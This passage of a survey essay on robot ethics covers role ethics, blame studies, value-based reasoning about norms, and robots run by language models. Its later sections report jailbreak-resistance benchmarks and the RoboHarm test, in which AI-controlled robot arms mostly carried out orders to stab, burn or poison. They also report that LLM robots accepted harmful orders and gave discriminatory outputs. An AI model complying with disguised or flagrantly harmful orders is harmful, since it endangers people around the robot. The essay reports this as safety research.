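This matters when the role itself is unjust. A robot that won't give its supervisor orders about rubbish does no harm. But suppose the staff on a hospital ward believe that a good junior never questions a consultant, and the robot has the role of a junior. If it sees the consultant pick up the wrong patient's medicine, its role requires it to keep quiet. A defender of role ethics can reply that the tradition asks people to reflect on their roles and help others become better, so a good junior would speak up. That is fair, but the robot then needs a way to recognise that the ward has the role wrong, and the patient's safety is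 a more obvious basis for that than anything in the role.

Wen and colleagues argue for combining roles with general norms, and warn that a robot's norms and roles may represent only the values of people in power. For example, a hospital that buys a robot decides whether it is a subordinate or a teammate, and junior staff and patients may have no say.

### Whether people blame robots by the same norms

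People may judge a robot that breaks a norm differently from a person who does. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) made the first comparison in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, using two online experiments with 316 people. When one person could be sacrificed to save several, participants expected a robot to make the sacrifice more than they expected a human to, and they blamed the robot more if it didn't.

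In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found the same asymmetry in three further studies, in which doing nothing let four people die. People blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, while the reverse was true for humans. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people's judgments of robots were closer to their judgments of humans when the robots looked more human-like. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found similar patterns in Japan and the United States, where people put more blame on robots that failed to intervene.

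Newer results are less consistent. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed agents that violated norms more than agents that conformed, and that the difference was the same for humans and machines. When a human and a machine were both involved, the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment that partly reversed the earlier pattern. In a trolley dilemma, people thought it less permissible and more blameworthy for an AI to act than for a human. In a similar dilemma set on a footbridge, they judged the two alike.

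Meier and colleagues' findings may be compatible with the earlier ones, because their study compared agents that kept a norm with agents that broke one, whereas every choice in the sacrifice dilemmas breaks a norm. People might hold robots to the same norms as humans but rank those norms differently for robots when they conflict. People may also find it easier to imagine why a human would hesitate to kill someone, and so excuse the human more readily. The reversed trolley result doesn't fit either explanation.

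Some of the disagreement may come from wording. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments with written stories. When the stories described the robot as if it had a mind, people held it more responsible for bad outcomes than for good ones, though they didn't think it had acted more intentionally. The pattern reversed when the researchers removed the mental descriptions. People may therefore judge a story in which the robot "decides" to let four people die differently from one in which it "does not change course".

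A designer should therefore ask staff what they would blame the robot for, especially where norms conflict, and should describe plainly what it does.

### What stories and videos cannot show

Nearly all of this evidence consists of what people said after reading a story or watching a clip. Jackson and Williams measured people's opinions about knocking over a computer but didn't test whether they would do it. They also leave open whether the effect would last after the experiment. Hanson and colleagues gave participants time to compare four refusals, but a porter pushing a trolley may want the shortest one.

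Live experiments are somewhat reassuring. *Good Robots, Bad Robots* combined an online survey with a smaller laboratory study in which people talked to the agents, and concluded that moral judgments of behaviour may not depend on whether the agent is a human or a robot. But in the study by Mott and colleagues, students who spoke to a robot in person responded somewhat differently from the online viewers. This could be because the robot was present, the sample was small, or the students all attended one engineering university.

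Even in the laboratory, the students were acting out a story, with no real money at stake and no teammate to betray. A robot on a hospital ward would refuse the same people repeatedly, and they would learn whether its refusals were sensible and whether it reported people who made improper requests. A hospital could study the effect of repeated refusals by having robots on different wards refuse improper requests in different ways, and counting over several months how often staff made such requests to the robots and to each other.

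## Using values to judge and choose norms

When a robot refuses a request because "people here don't do that", a nurse may reasonably ask why. The robot could answer with a stated value, for example that making way for trolleys keeps patients safe and spares them distress. It could also use that value to recognise when making way would do neither.

In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, Sileno and Zurek (2026) describe a simple design in which norms limit what the robot may do and the robot uses values to choose among the remaining actions. They add that the norms may exclude actions that would serve those values better, so the norms also need to be evaluated. The robot could do this while it works, or a designer could do it beforehand.

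### Weighing arguments under a ranking of values

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, want agents to evaluate norms as they act. They object to designs that make forbidden actions impossible, and illustrate the problem with bollards at the entrance to a park. A town can prove that the bollards will keep vehicles out, but if someone in the park has a heart attack, they will also keep out the ambulance, endangering a person they were meant to protect.

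Their alternative has five steps:

1. Describe the situation as a set of states and the moves between them. Each move combines what everyone does at the same moment, because the result of one agent's action depends on what the others do.
2. Label each move to show which values it promotes, which it demotes and which it leaves unaffected.
3. Turn the labels into arguments, such as "do this, because it promotes safety" or "don't do this, because it demotes safety". Some arguments look one move further ahead, to what an action would make possible or put at risk.
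4. Look for objections. The situation may not be as the argument claims, the action may not have the predicted effect, or the effect may not really promote the value.
5. Compare the arguments under a ranking of the values. An argument defeats another only if its own value ranks at least as high.

If the delivery robot drove on past a trolley, it would get the medicines to the ward sooner but hold up the patient on the trolley. If the patient's comfort ranks above punctuality, the argument against driving on defeats the argument for it, and the robot waits. With the opposite ranking, the robot drives on. An objection, such as that the trolley is empty, could also change the result.

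The method can also explain why a community has a particular norm. Bench-Capon and Modgil think the ant in Aesop's fable can justify refusing to feed the grasshopper by ranking justice above the grasshopper's life. In the parable of the Prodigal Son, a father in much the same position ranks mercy above justice and takes his son back. They suggest a compromise in which people must grant a first request for food but may not grant another.

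### Breaking the law to pass a parked car

Their main example is the UK law that drivers keep to the left, which serves progress and safety by preventing collisions. In their scenario, an obstacle such as a parked car blocks your lane while another car is coming towards you, and both of you could stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 combinations of actions. The values are each driver's progress and safety, and pedestrians' safety.

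| What you do | What the other driver does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow down | Anything | You hit the obstacle, which demotes your progress and safety |
| Stop | Anything | You are safe but make no progress |
| Change lane | Continues or slows down | A head-on collision demotes progress and safety for both of you |
| Change lane | Stops | The other driver loses progress |
| Change lane | Changes lane | The other driver loses progress and safety |
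| Change lane | Mounts the pavement | Pedestrians may be hurt |
| Mount the pavement | Anything | Pedestrians may be hurt |

Continuing, slowing down and stopping all obey the law, but each demotes at least one value that the law exists to promote, which is a reason to consider breaking it. Changing lane works well if the other driver stops but is disastrous if they don't. A driver who ranks safety above progress will therefore stop and wait, while a reckless driver who ranks progress higher will change lane and hope the other driver stops.

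If nobody is coming, changing lane endangers no one. It ranks above waiting behind the obstacle and above mounting the pavement, where there might be a pedestrian. The ranking therefore supports breaking the law by changing lane rather than by mounting the pavement.

nuTonomy's ranked rulebook could give the same answer, as could an explicit rule such as "keep left, unless you are passing an obstacle and nothing is coming". Reasoning with values should have an advantage when nobody has written the exception. The robot that blocks the fire door by waiting at the wall during an alarm would have a reason to leave if it ranked people's safe passage highly. It could also compare ways to leave, and reversing into an empty side room would be better than joining the crowd in the doorway.

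Someone still has to supply the model and its labels, and a robot cannot find the argument if it has no information that people will head for that door. But this is easier for the designer than writing exceptions, because one fact about what blocks a doorway can help with many norms, while an exception helps with only one.

Using a ranking is a more serious limitation. Bench-Capon and Modgil compare values in pairs, consider only the highest-ranked value that a move affects, and ignore how much the move affects it. As with strictly ranked rulebooks, the slightest risk to safety can outweigh any amount of progress, which implies that the car should never drive at all. They accept that accounting for the degree to which a move affects a value needs more work, and suggest calculating expected values when it is uncertain what the other driver will do. However, like the utilitarian calculation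 for rolling stops, this requires the kind of numbers that using a ranking avoids.

### Computing which norms to enact

A designer can also use values to choose norms before anyone has to follow them. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) start with a list of candidate norms and a ranking of values, then calculate which norms a society should enact.

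For each value, every action gets two scores between −1 and 1. One, *a*⁺, measures how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and the other, *a*⁻, how praiseworthy it is not to. They cannot both be positive or both be negative. An obligation to perform the action then promotes the value by

(*a*⁺ − *a*⁻) / 2.

A prohibition has the same score with the opposite sign, and a permission has some fraction of the obligation's score, which the designer chooses.

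The ranking also has to become numbers. In the version that Serramia and colleagues use as an illustration, the lowest value has a weight of 1, and each higher value has a weight one greater than the sum of all those below it. Four values would have weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8. A norm's total is the sum of its scores for all the values, each multiplied by that value's weight. The program then solves

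maximise Σ xᵢ × (total of norm i),

where xᵢ is 1 if the society enacts norm i and 0 if it doesn't. If two norms are incompatible, or one makes the other redundant, then xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1, so the society can enact at most one of them. Ordinary optimisation software can solve this.

In their small example, agents find litter in their way. Civility ranks above timeliness, so civility has a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1. For civility, cleaning up the litter is worth 0.8 and leaving it is neutral, so an obligation to clean it up scores 0.4. Permissions count as much as obligations, and the society can enact only one of the three norms.

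| Candidate norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| You must clean up litter in your way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| You must clean up all the litter you see | 0.5 | −1 | 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| You may kick litter out of your way | −1 | 1 | 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1 |

The program chooses the duty to clean up litter in one's way. If timeliness ranked above civility, the totals would be −0.6, −1.5 and 1, and the program would let everyone kick litter aside. The choice also depends on the scores. If cleaning up litter in one's path were worth only 0.4 for civility instead of 0.8, the duty to do so would total −0.1, and no option would score higher than enacting nothing.

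The formula also ignores the burden of adding another norm. A norm with a total barely above zero is enacted unless it clashes with a better one, even if people already have too many norms to remember.

Serramia and colleagues also apply the method to the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey, to decide whether three countries should permit adoption by same-sex couples and justified divorce. They use two values, religion and permissiveness. The weight of religion is the share of people who consider religion important, and the weight of permissiveness is the share who don't. Each group's opinions are used as the scores for its value. In Sweden, the total for permitting adoption is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. In Albania it is −0.62. By this method, Sweden and the Czech Republic should permit both adoption and divorce, and Albania should prohibit both.

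This calculation uses values much less than it seems to. The weights are the two groups' shares of the respondents, and the scores appear to be each group's average answer. If so, the total is the average answer of everyone surveyed, which measures public opinion, and the method would give a same-sex couple in Albania no more protection than a majority vote would. The litter example does not have this problem, because its weights and scores don't come from counting people. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is "inherently utilitarian" and assumes someone already knows the society's values and the norms worth considering.

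### When norms and values both change

Norms chosen in this way can go out of date. In their 2026 proposal, Ajmeri and colleagues consider systems made up of people, organisations and software agents that act for them. Such a system is in value–norm equilibrium when its norms and its members' values fit together, so that people can follow the norms without acting against their values. It can lose this fit when members join or leave, values shift, or circumstances change. For example, a vaccination requirement may outlast the pandemic that justified it, or most passengers may ignore a strict mask-wearing norm.

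Two processes would restore the fit between an organisation's norms and its members' values. In norm revision, the organisation changes its norms. In value reflection, a member reconsiders how important different values are, or notices a preference they had been unaware of. Software agents would watch for repeated conflicts and prompt this reflection, consulting the people they act for when necessary.

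Ajmeri and colleagues describe a research programme and report no working system. Researchers would first need a way to represent norms and values so that a program can compare them, and a measure of whether people comply out of conviction or fear of punishment. They don't yet know how large a mismatch between norms and values should trigger a revision, or how fast both can change before people can no longer coordinate. Existing methods for revising norms mostly respond to how well the norms work or how many people comply, rather than to values, and structured reflection on values hardly exists.

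Even if all this worked, an equilibrium could be bad. On a ward where junior nurses have come to believe they should never question a consultant, norms and values fit perfectly. A hospital could also reach equilibrium by persuading its staff to value whatever the rules require. Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to respect autonomy and pluralism, and accept that some disobedience may be desirable. But a measure of fit alone cannot show whether the norms or the values ought to change.

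### Standards that the people affected could accept

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard that depends neither on what most people prefer nor on how well people have adapted to their norms. It argues against the view that an AI system serving many people should maximise their combined preferences. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports that view. If every person and the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does, then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

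Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people satisfy these axioms, since some options are too different for a person to rank, and comparing one person's gain with another's loss is even harder. Adding up stated preferences might show that most users enjoy a program that reproduces copyrighted stories, but it wouldn't settle whether the copyright holders should have a veto. And if most of the people who judge a system's output don't notice some form of discrimination, the system will learn to overlook it too.

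They would instead give each system standards that suit its social role, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A personal assistant should help its user without harming others, and leave choices with no clearly best answer to the user. Learned rewards still suit narrow tasks where people readily trade one thing for another, such as price for quality when buying groceries. A delivery robot could probably learn its routes this way.

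Negotiation can be unfair, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss what makes an agreement fair. It may be enough for everyone to gain compared with a fair starting point. They lean towards a more demanding test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which requires a standard to be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

This test does well on two of the hospital cases. The utilitarian robot blocked a patient's trolley to save twenty people two seconds each. The patient could reasonably reject a standard that allows this. None of the twenty could reasonably object to waiting two seconds, and on the usual reading of Scanlon, their complaints can't be combined to outweigh the patient's. Role ethics had trouble with a ward where being a good junior means keeping quiet when a consultant picks up the wrong medicine. Patients could reasonably reject that version of the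 role, even if all the staff accept it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have several replies to the concern that people may fail to agree on standards. A system can follow standards that people would agree to if they negotiated, much like Levine's virtual bargains. If a system hardly affects anyone else, each party can run its own system. If it does affect others, people have good reason to agree at least on minimum safety standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people will agree on standards more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome.

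The last reply is convincing, but the others help less in a hospital. Everyone shares the corridor, so patients can't each have a robot with different manners. If patients are too ill to negotiate, someone has to imagine what they would accept, and that person may be the designer whose judgment the agreement was supposed to replace.

### Who ranks the values

A ranking of values is a moral opinion, and a company that chooses one for its robots imposes that opinion on everyone those robots meet. Bench-Capon and Modgil reply that designers can look for the ranking in a society's court decisions. Programs can already search for the ranking that best explains a set of cases. Statistical learning tends to find the common rule and miss an exception established by a single senior court ruling. Judges give their reasons in public, but they have rarely had to choose between answering a visitor's question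 and protecting a patient's comfort.

Their other source is stories with a moral, which people already use to teach children. But these stories rank values differently. The fable of the ant ranks justice above mercy and the parable of the Prodigal Son does the opposite, so the person who chooses the story also decides the ranking.

Often several rankings will fit the evidence. Bench-Capon and Modgil think it may be good for agents to use different ones, since giving them all the same ranking would impose the designer's view. Such variation may suit a large society better than a single ward, where staff would have to remember which robot puts punctuality first.

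Other approaches face the same objection, because somebody also has to choose the weights of norms and decide whose feedback a reward model learns from. A ranking of five or six values is at least short enough for a hospital to publish and patients to dispute. The contractualist answer, that the people affected should decide, is the best in principle, though it takes the most work.

### Whether vague values can settle a case

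Almost everyone on a ward favours dignity, but they may disagree about whether a robot should wake a patient to ask permission to enter. The European survey shows how much such disagreements matter. Sweden and the Czech Republic ranked the two values in the same order, yet religious respondents judged adoption by same-sex couples favourably in Sweden (0.44) and slightly unfavourably in the Czech Republic (−0.09). Even non-religious Albanians, whose answers defined permissiveness there, judged it unfavourably (−0.58).

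In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza argue that vague value labels are only a starting point. In their method, the owners, builders and users of a system first agree on labels, such as safety and efficiency for a city's traffic system. They then turn each label into things they can measure, such as the number and severity of accidents or the average speed on certain routes at peak times. Finally, they choose norms and other means of promoting these values, set targets, and check whether the system meets them.

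This reveals disagreements early, when people can still resolve them. But a measure can leave out part of the value. If a hospital measures dignity by how often the robot enters while a patient is dressing, the robot can get a perfect score by never visiting patients who dress slowly.

Sileno and Zurek suggest that newcomers to a group learn its norms first, because norms take less effort to apply, and need its values mainly for hard cases. A robot that has learned to knock on doors doesn't need a concept of dignity until it comes to a patient behind a curtain, where it can't knock. Even a vague idea of dignity then gives it a reason to speak before pulling the curtain back.

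### Whether people can predict a robot that may break norms

*Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) points out that norms simplify interactions because people know what to expect. A porter who knows that robots always pull in to the wall can keep pushing the trolley at full speed. If robots sometimes have good reasons not to pull in, the porter has to slow down and watch. Sileno and Zurek observe that violations are also easier to spot when a norm prescribes conduct, because nobody has to wait for the consequences. For example, the porter can see whether the robot is at the wall, but not whether it has done its best for the patients.

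Bench-Capon and Modgil expect agents to follow norms most of the time and to reason from values only occasionally. They also borrow the philosopher R. M. Hare's idea that someone who has thought through a difficult case can turn the answer into a simple principle for next time. American courts did something similar when they worked out an exception for cars to the constitutional limits on police searches. A robot could likewise add "do not wait in front of the fire door during an alarm" to its norms, where staff can read it and object. A robot that never breaks a norm may be predictable but still get in the way in an emergency, for example by blocking an ambulance.

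These replies work better for the ranking than for the robot's perception. Someone who has read the ranking can often work out what the robot should do in a given situation, but can't easily tell what situation the robot has detected. If a car fails to detect an oncoming motorcycle, it will pull out round the obstacle, whereas a car that never crosses the centre line would stay where it was. Permission to break norms therefore makes errors of perception more dangerous. Bench-Capon and Modgil worked out their example on paper, so it doesn't show how often such errors would occur.

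How much freedom a robot should have to break a norm depends on what happens if it is wrong. If a delivery robot mistakes an alarm test for a fire and leaves the wall to clear the door, it loses a minute. It can reasonably make that decision itself and say aloud what it is doing. But if it thinks it has found a good reason to take medicine to a different patient, it should ask a nurse.

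## Robots run by language models

A robot that asks a nurse about a situation nobody foresaw has to describe it in ordinary words and then act on the answer. Few robots could do this before engineers began running them on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text.

### From a request to a movement

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can describe a corridor but can't steer a robot along it. A vision-language-action model takes the same input and produces motor commands. Google DeepMind's robots use both. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that interprets a person's request, observes the room, works out the steps and sends them to the action model. It then tracks progress until the robot has finished, and can correct a step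 that fails. In one demonstration, a humanoid robot was told to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. It walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin.

In the hospital corridor, such a robot would receive camera images, the visitor's question and some standing instructions from the hospital. The reasoning model might write a short plan: pull in to the wall, say "one moment, please", wait for the trolley, give directions. The action model would turn the first step into wheel movements while the reasoning model watched for the trolley to pass. The robot would do this without having been given a norm about trolleys, a weight for the patient's delay or a rule for lost visitors. It would have to plan quickly, because even a perfect plan would be too late if the porter had already had to stop. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing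 Gemini Robotics ER 2*, stress that a robot's reasoning has to keep up with the physical world.

### Four strategies in one model

This robot doesn't fit any of the four strategies neatly, because its behaviour can come from all of them at once.

| Guidance | How it gets into the model | What differs from earlier designs |
|---|---|---|
| Community norms | Text in which people describe, demand and complain about behaviour | No separate record of whose norm it is, or of its prevalence and demand |
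| Explicit rules | Written instructions that accompany each request | The model interprets the rules, and people may talk it out of them |
| Codified ethical theories | Books and arguments in the training text, or principles in the instructions | The model can argue from a theory without calculating by it |
| Learned values | Feedback on the model's answers | Written reasons can be part of the training |

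The norms a language model absorbs from its training text are the most unusual part. People write advice columns, complaints about queue-jumpers and stories in which somebody gets told off, so the text contains evidence of what people demand as well as what they do. It also contains evidence of what they prohibit, which is hard to learn by watching. But hardly any of the people who wrote the text have worked on this ward, so the model may not have absorbed the ward's own norms. The hospital can add those to the instructions, where they function as written rules.

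It is also hard to tell which source produced a given action. A robot that moves over to the wall and cites the hospital's rule might have moved over without it. An engineer can check by deleting or reversing the rule and running the same scene again. If the robot still moves over when its instructions tell it to keep going, the hospital's rule did not cause the action.

### Recognising who is doing what

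In 2019, Malle and colleagues considered machines still unable to recognise the relations that define a context, such as a person in a certain role performing a certain action in a certain place. Two difficulties were that these relations unfold over different lengths of time and that a scene contains far too many possible relations to check them all.

Both difficulties are now much smaller. According to Parada, ER 2 can identify exactly when key events happen, and when a task begins and ends, in tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. General-purpose models have improved too. Rao (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* that Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a test of physical and spatial problems. Argon also controlled a four-legged robot that learned to step on the pedal of a bin and throw away cans, after building a simulation of the bin for practice.

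Recognising people's roles takes more than spatial skill, however. A robot could measure the gap beside a trolley to the centimetre and still mistake the porter for a visitor. *EgoNormia* (2025) tests social understanding more directly, using first-person videos of people interacting. The model has to choose the most appropriate action and the best justification for it. People got 92% right, while the best model in early 2025 got 45%. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores show the gap in early 2025 rather than the gap today.

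Part of the difficulty may be getting a model to consider the right things. *When to Make Exceptions*, the 2022 paper on queue-jumping, also tested language models on its cases. In its method, a model answered several questions before giving a verdict, including whether the action broke a rule, what the rule was for, and who would end up better or worse off. This method predicted people's judgments better than seven existing models, by 6.2 points on F1, a standard accuracy measure. The improvement suggests that a model can use the purpose of a norm when prompted to consider it. It doesn't show that a robot would consider the purpose unprompted when it had to act quickly.

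### Rules written from imagined accidents

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models take instructions in English, so this is no longer much of an obstacle. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents constitutions for robots, which are lists of safety rules in ordinary language that go at the start of the model's instructions.

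Asimov's own stories show why three general laws might not be enough. In *Runaround*, a robot called Speedy has orders to fetch fuel from a dangerous place. Its duty to obey and its duty to protect itself balance out, so it circles the fuel pool until a human steps into danger and the first law overrides both.

Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, generated their rules from everyday scenes instead:

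1. They took a picture of a real home or office from videos that robots and people with head-mounted cameras had recorded.
2. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, proposed a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator made the change.
3. The model wrote several contexts for the new picture, each with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions. Picking up a chainsaw to cut off a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the table.
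4. In the same step, the model wrote rules that would exclude the undesirable instructions.

The researchers also drew on hospital injury reports and on ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. They then assembled the rules into constitutions of different lengths.

Models also amended the rules automatically. One method uses counterfactuals, which change the facts of a case to see whether the answer should change too. A similar process produces harder test questions. One question, for example, is whether it is less safe to drive a riding lawnmower across a steep, slippery slope or up and down it. In the harder version, the mower has rollover protection and excellent traction but also a known fault. Amending tended to make constitutions more general, and it raised one generated constitution's agreement with people's judgments from 68.7% to 80.6%.

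In the ASIMOV benchmark, a model must judge whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation or violates a given constitution. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions or actions and 1,140 human labels. Agreement reached 84.3% with a generated constitution, higher than with human-written constitutions or none.

That still leaves disagreement in about one case in six. People probably differ on some of these cases too, since the researchers acknowledge that desirability is subjective. The comparison also somewhat favours the generated constitutions, because the same process produced both the rules and the test questions. A person who wrote rules without seeing such scenes was less likely to cover them.

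The benchmark is also an easier test of perception than it appears. A typical question states in words that the robot is a recycling robot and that a young child is watching it. Malle and colleagues thought machines could not recognise this kind of relation, but here the model can read it in the question. The instruction to "ignore the child" is suspicious even without the picture. To address this, Sermanet and colleagues added a smaller set of questions by hand. One asks about placing either paper or a finger under an object, which nobody can answer without seeing the object.

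### What a constitution can explain

A robot with a constitution can cite the rule behind its decision. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. Gemini's output stated that this violated a rule about identifying and addressing potential hazards, gave the rule's number, and proposed turning the stove off first. A cook could dispute that answer or ask the hospital to change the rule.

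But "address potential hazards", like an instruction not to disturb the peace of a park, requires judgment to apply, and here the model makes that judgment based on its training. The constitution is therefore a poorer guide to what the robot will do than a rule about stopping within five metres of a trolley. The model may also cite a rule to justify an answer that the rule did not influence.

Sermanet and colleagues found that a short, general constitution relies more on the underlying model being well-intentioned, while a long, prescriptive one holds up better if someone has tampered with the model, so they looked for a length in between. They do not recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws, cultures and workplaces differ. They value constitutions mainly because people can read and change them.

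A hospital could use the same method with pictures of its own wards. The resulting rules would cover wet floors, oxygen cylinders and children near lifts, but probably not each ward's manners, because manners don't prevent accidents.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5 and disguised orders

Google DeepMind has since extended its safety tests. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, tests whether models recognise everyday dangers, such as a box that may be too heavy to lift or a hot cup of coffee being handed to a child. ASIMOV-Agentic, a newer benchmark released with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls from the action model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Parada calls ER 2 the company's safest robotics model to date at following safety constraints and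 at detecting people nearby, which lets it stop the robot if someone comes too close. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that its models' ability to detect people and stop work "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a hospital would still want an ordinary sensor that cuts the motors.

The next version followed on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), gives the results. Across more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows and serving food with tongs, success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on task type. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked out metal brackets and placed them in order with 96% success, but the company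 did not disclose the number of attempts.

The safety results released that day concern jailbreaks, which are instructions worded to get a model past its safeguards. A new open-source benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, contains hundreds of unsafe requests that look like routine tasks. Argon resisted 99.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 82% for ER 2. Neither figure is for Gemini Robotics 2.5. The Chinese report treats both figures as scores on the new benchmark, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) points out that the company did not identify the 99.5% as one.

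A defence that blocks 99.5% of attempts is a large improvement on one that blocks 82%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or 86%, against the 82% defence and about 5% against the 99.5% defence. But a robot in a public corridor meets a lot of people, and after 200 attempts the chance that at least one had got past the 99.5% defence would be 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since someone who finds a wording that works can share it.

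### Recognising a bad order and refusing it

Most of these tests measure whether a model judges an instruction correctly, but the robot's actions may not match the model's judgment.

In September 2026 Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three AI models controlled real two-armed robots and were told to perform five hazardous tasks. Popular AI (2026) reports in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* that there were only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials. Twenty came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, each model faced each task 20 times, so this model refused that task every time, and the other combinations of model and task produced 2 refusals in 280 trials.

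Two of the three models were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were among the most capable available. They could very likely have recognised most of these orders as dangerous if asked. The question probably didn't come up, because a model whose task is to produce the next movement may do so without assessing the order. However, the number of refusals does not measure injuries. An arm that fumbles the knife or stays still does no harm, and a model that outputs only movements may have no way to refuse in words.

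One remedy is to make the judgment a separate step. Sermanet and colleagues propose a constitutional check in which the model assesses whether an instruction breaks the rules, and they showed that a robot could reject actions on this basis. This check resembles Arkin's ethical governor, except that it uses a language model and can therefore consider cases no rule mentions. The model can also be misled, perhaps by the same wording that misled the planner. Popular AI sensibly concludes that refusals are a weak physical safeguard and that the machinery needs its own limits, such as a cap on force.

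Physical limits do little to make a robot follow ordinary norms. A speed limit can keep it from injuring a patient on a trolley, but not from blocking the way or ignoring a visitor. RoboHarm's orders were flagrantly dangerous, and if a robot carries out an order to stab something, there is little reason to be confident that it will notice a mild discourtesy and stop.

### Prejudice in the training data

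Text and pictures from the internet contain people's prejudices along with their norms. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) had a simulated robot arm put blocks with photographs of faces into a box. The robot used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to interpret the commands. When told to pack the "criminal" block, it chose Black men's faces about 10% more often than white men's. A face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal, so the robot should have done nothing.

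Newer language models have shown similar faults. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues gave models tasks that a robot might face among people. Some outputs labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people as untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. A robot that acted on such labels would treat some people worse without being told to. Models also accepted harmful orders, such as taking away someone's mobility aid. The researchers examined the models' written outputs, not the actions of a physical robot, and developers have released many better models since.

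A robot that answers some visitors promptly and keeps its distance from others injures nobody, and each of its actions may look acceptable on its own. A constitution drawn up from accidents would therefore not necessarily prevent this behaviour. Feedback training may not prevent it either if the people giving feedback see only one conversation at a time. To detect it, a hospital would have to run the same corridor scene many times, changing only the visitor's appearance, accent or use of a wheelchair, and compare the robot's responses.

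### Scheutz on norm alignment

Scheutz, who worked with Malle on the 2019 paper, thinks "value alignment" is the wrong name for the task. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, he proposes "norm alignment", arguing that machines don't have values and that norms are a society's way of regulating behaviour, not individual assessments. Holding an open umbrella over his head during a meeting, he says, would not violate anyone's values but would clearly be outside the norms.

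A robot could not work out the umbrella norm from values alone. The example doesn't show that norms are enough, since criticising a bad norm on a ward requires appeal to something else. Scheutz seems to allow for this, because he would start with the law and larger principles, such as "don't kill, don't steal, be polite", and then have the robot pick up local norms. On Malle and colleagues' definitions, politeness looks more like a value than a norm, because it applies to so many actions and contexts. If machines have no values because they don't care about anything, it is unclear in what sense they have norms.

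Scheutz's practical worry about language models is stronger. They produce whatever seems likely, so they could invent a plausible norm that a robot would then act on. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it summarised his work well but included a book he never wrote. Scheutz therefore wants safeguards outside the model. He has patented a method that copies the robot's operating system and tests its behaviour in simulation. If the copy fails, the system can override the robot's intended action or shut the robot down. His laboratory's robots also accept new facts only from trusted people.

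### OpenAI's turn toward judgment

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. It covers the models generally rather than robots in particular, but such models can now control robots. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values. Models should serve what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open about what they do, help people make their own choices, and act with care. The company wants models to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation.

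Norms play a subordinate role in this scheme. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and the update adds a default about following social norms. Scheutz would have a robot learn norms because its community demands them, whereas a model under the Spec follows them as part of caring about the people its actions affect. This at least suggests a reason to depart from a norm that harms those people.

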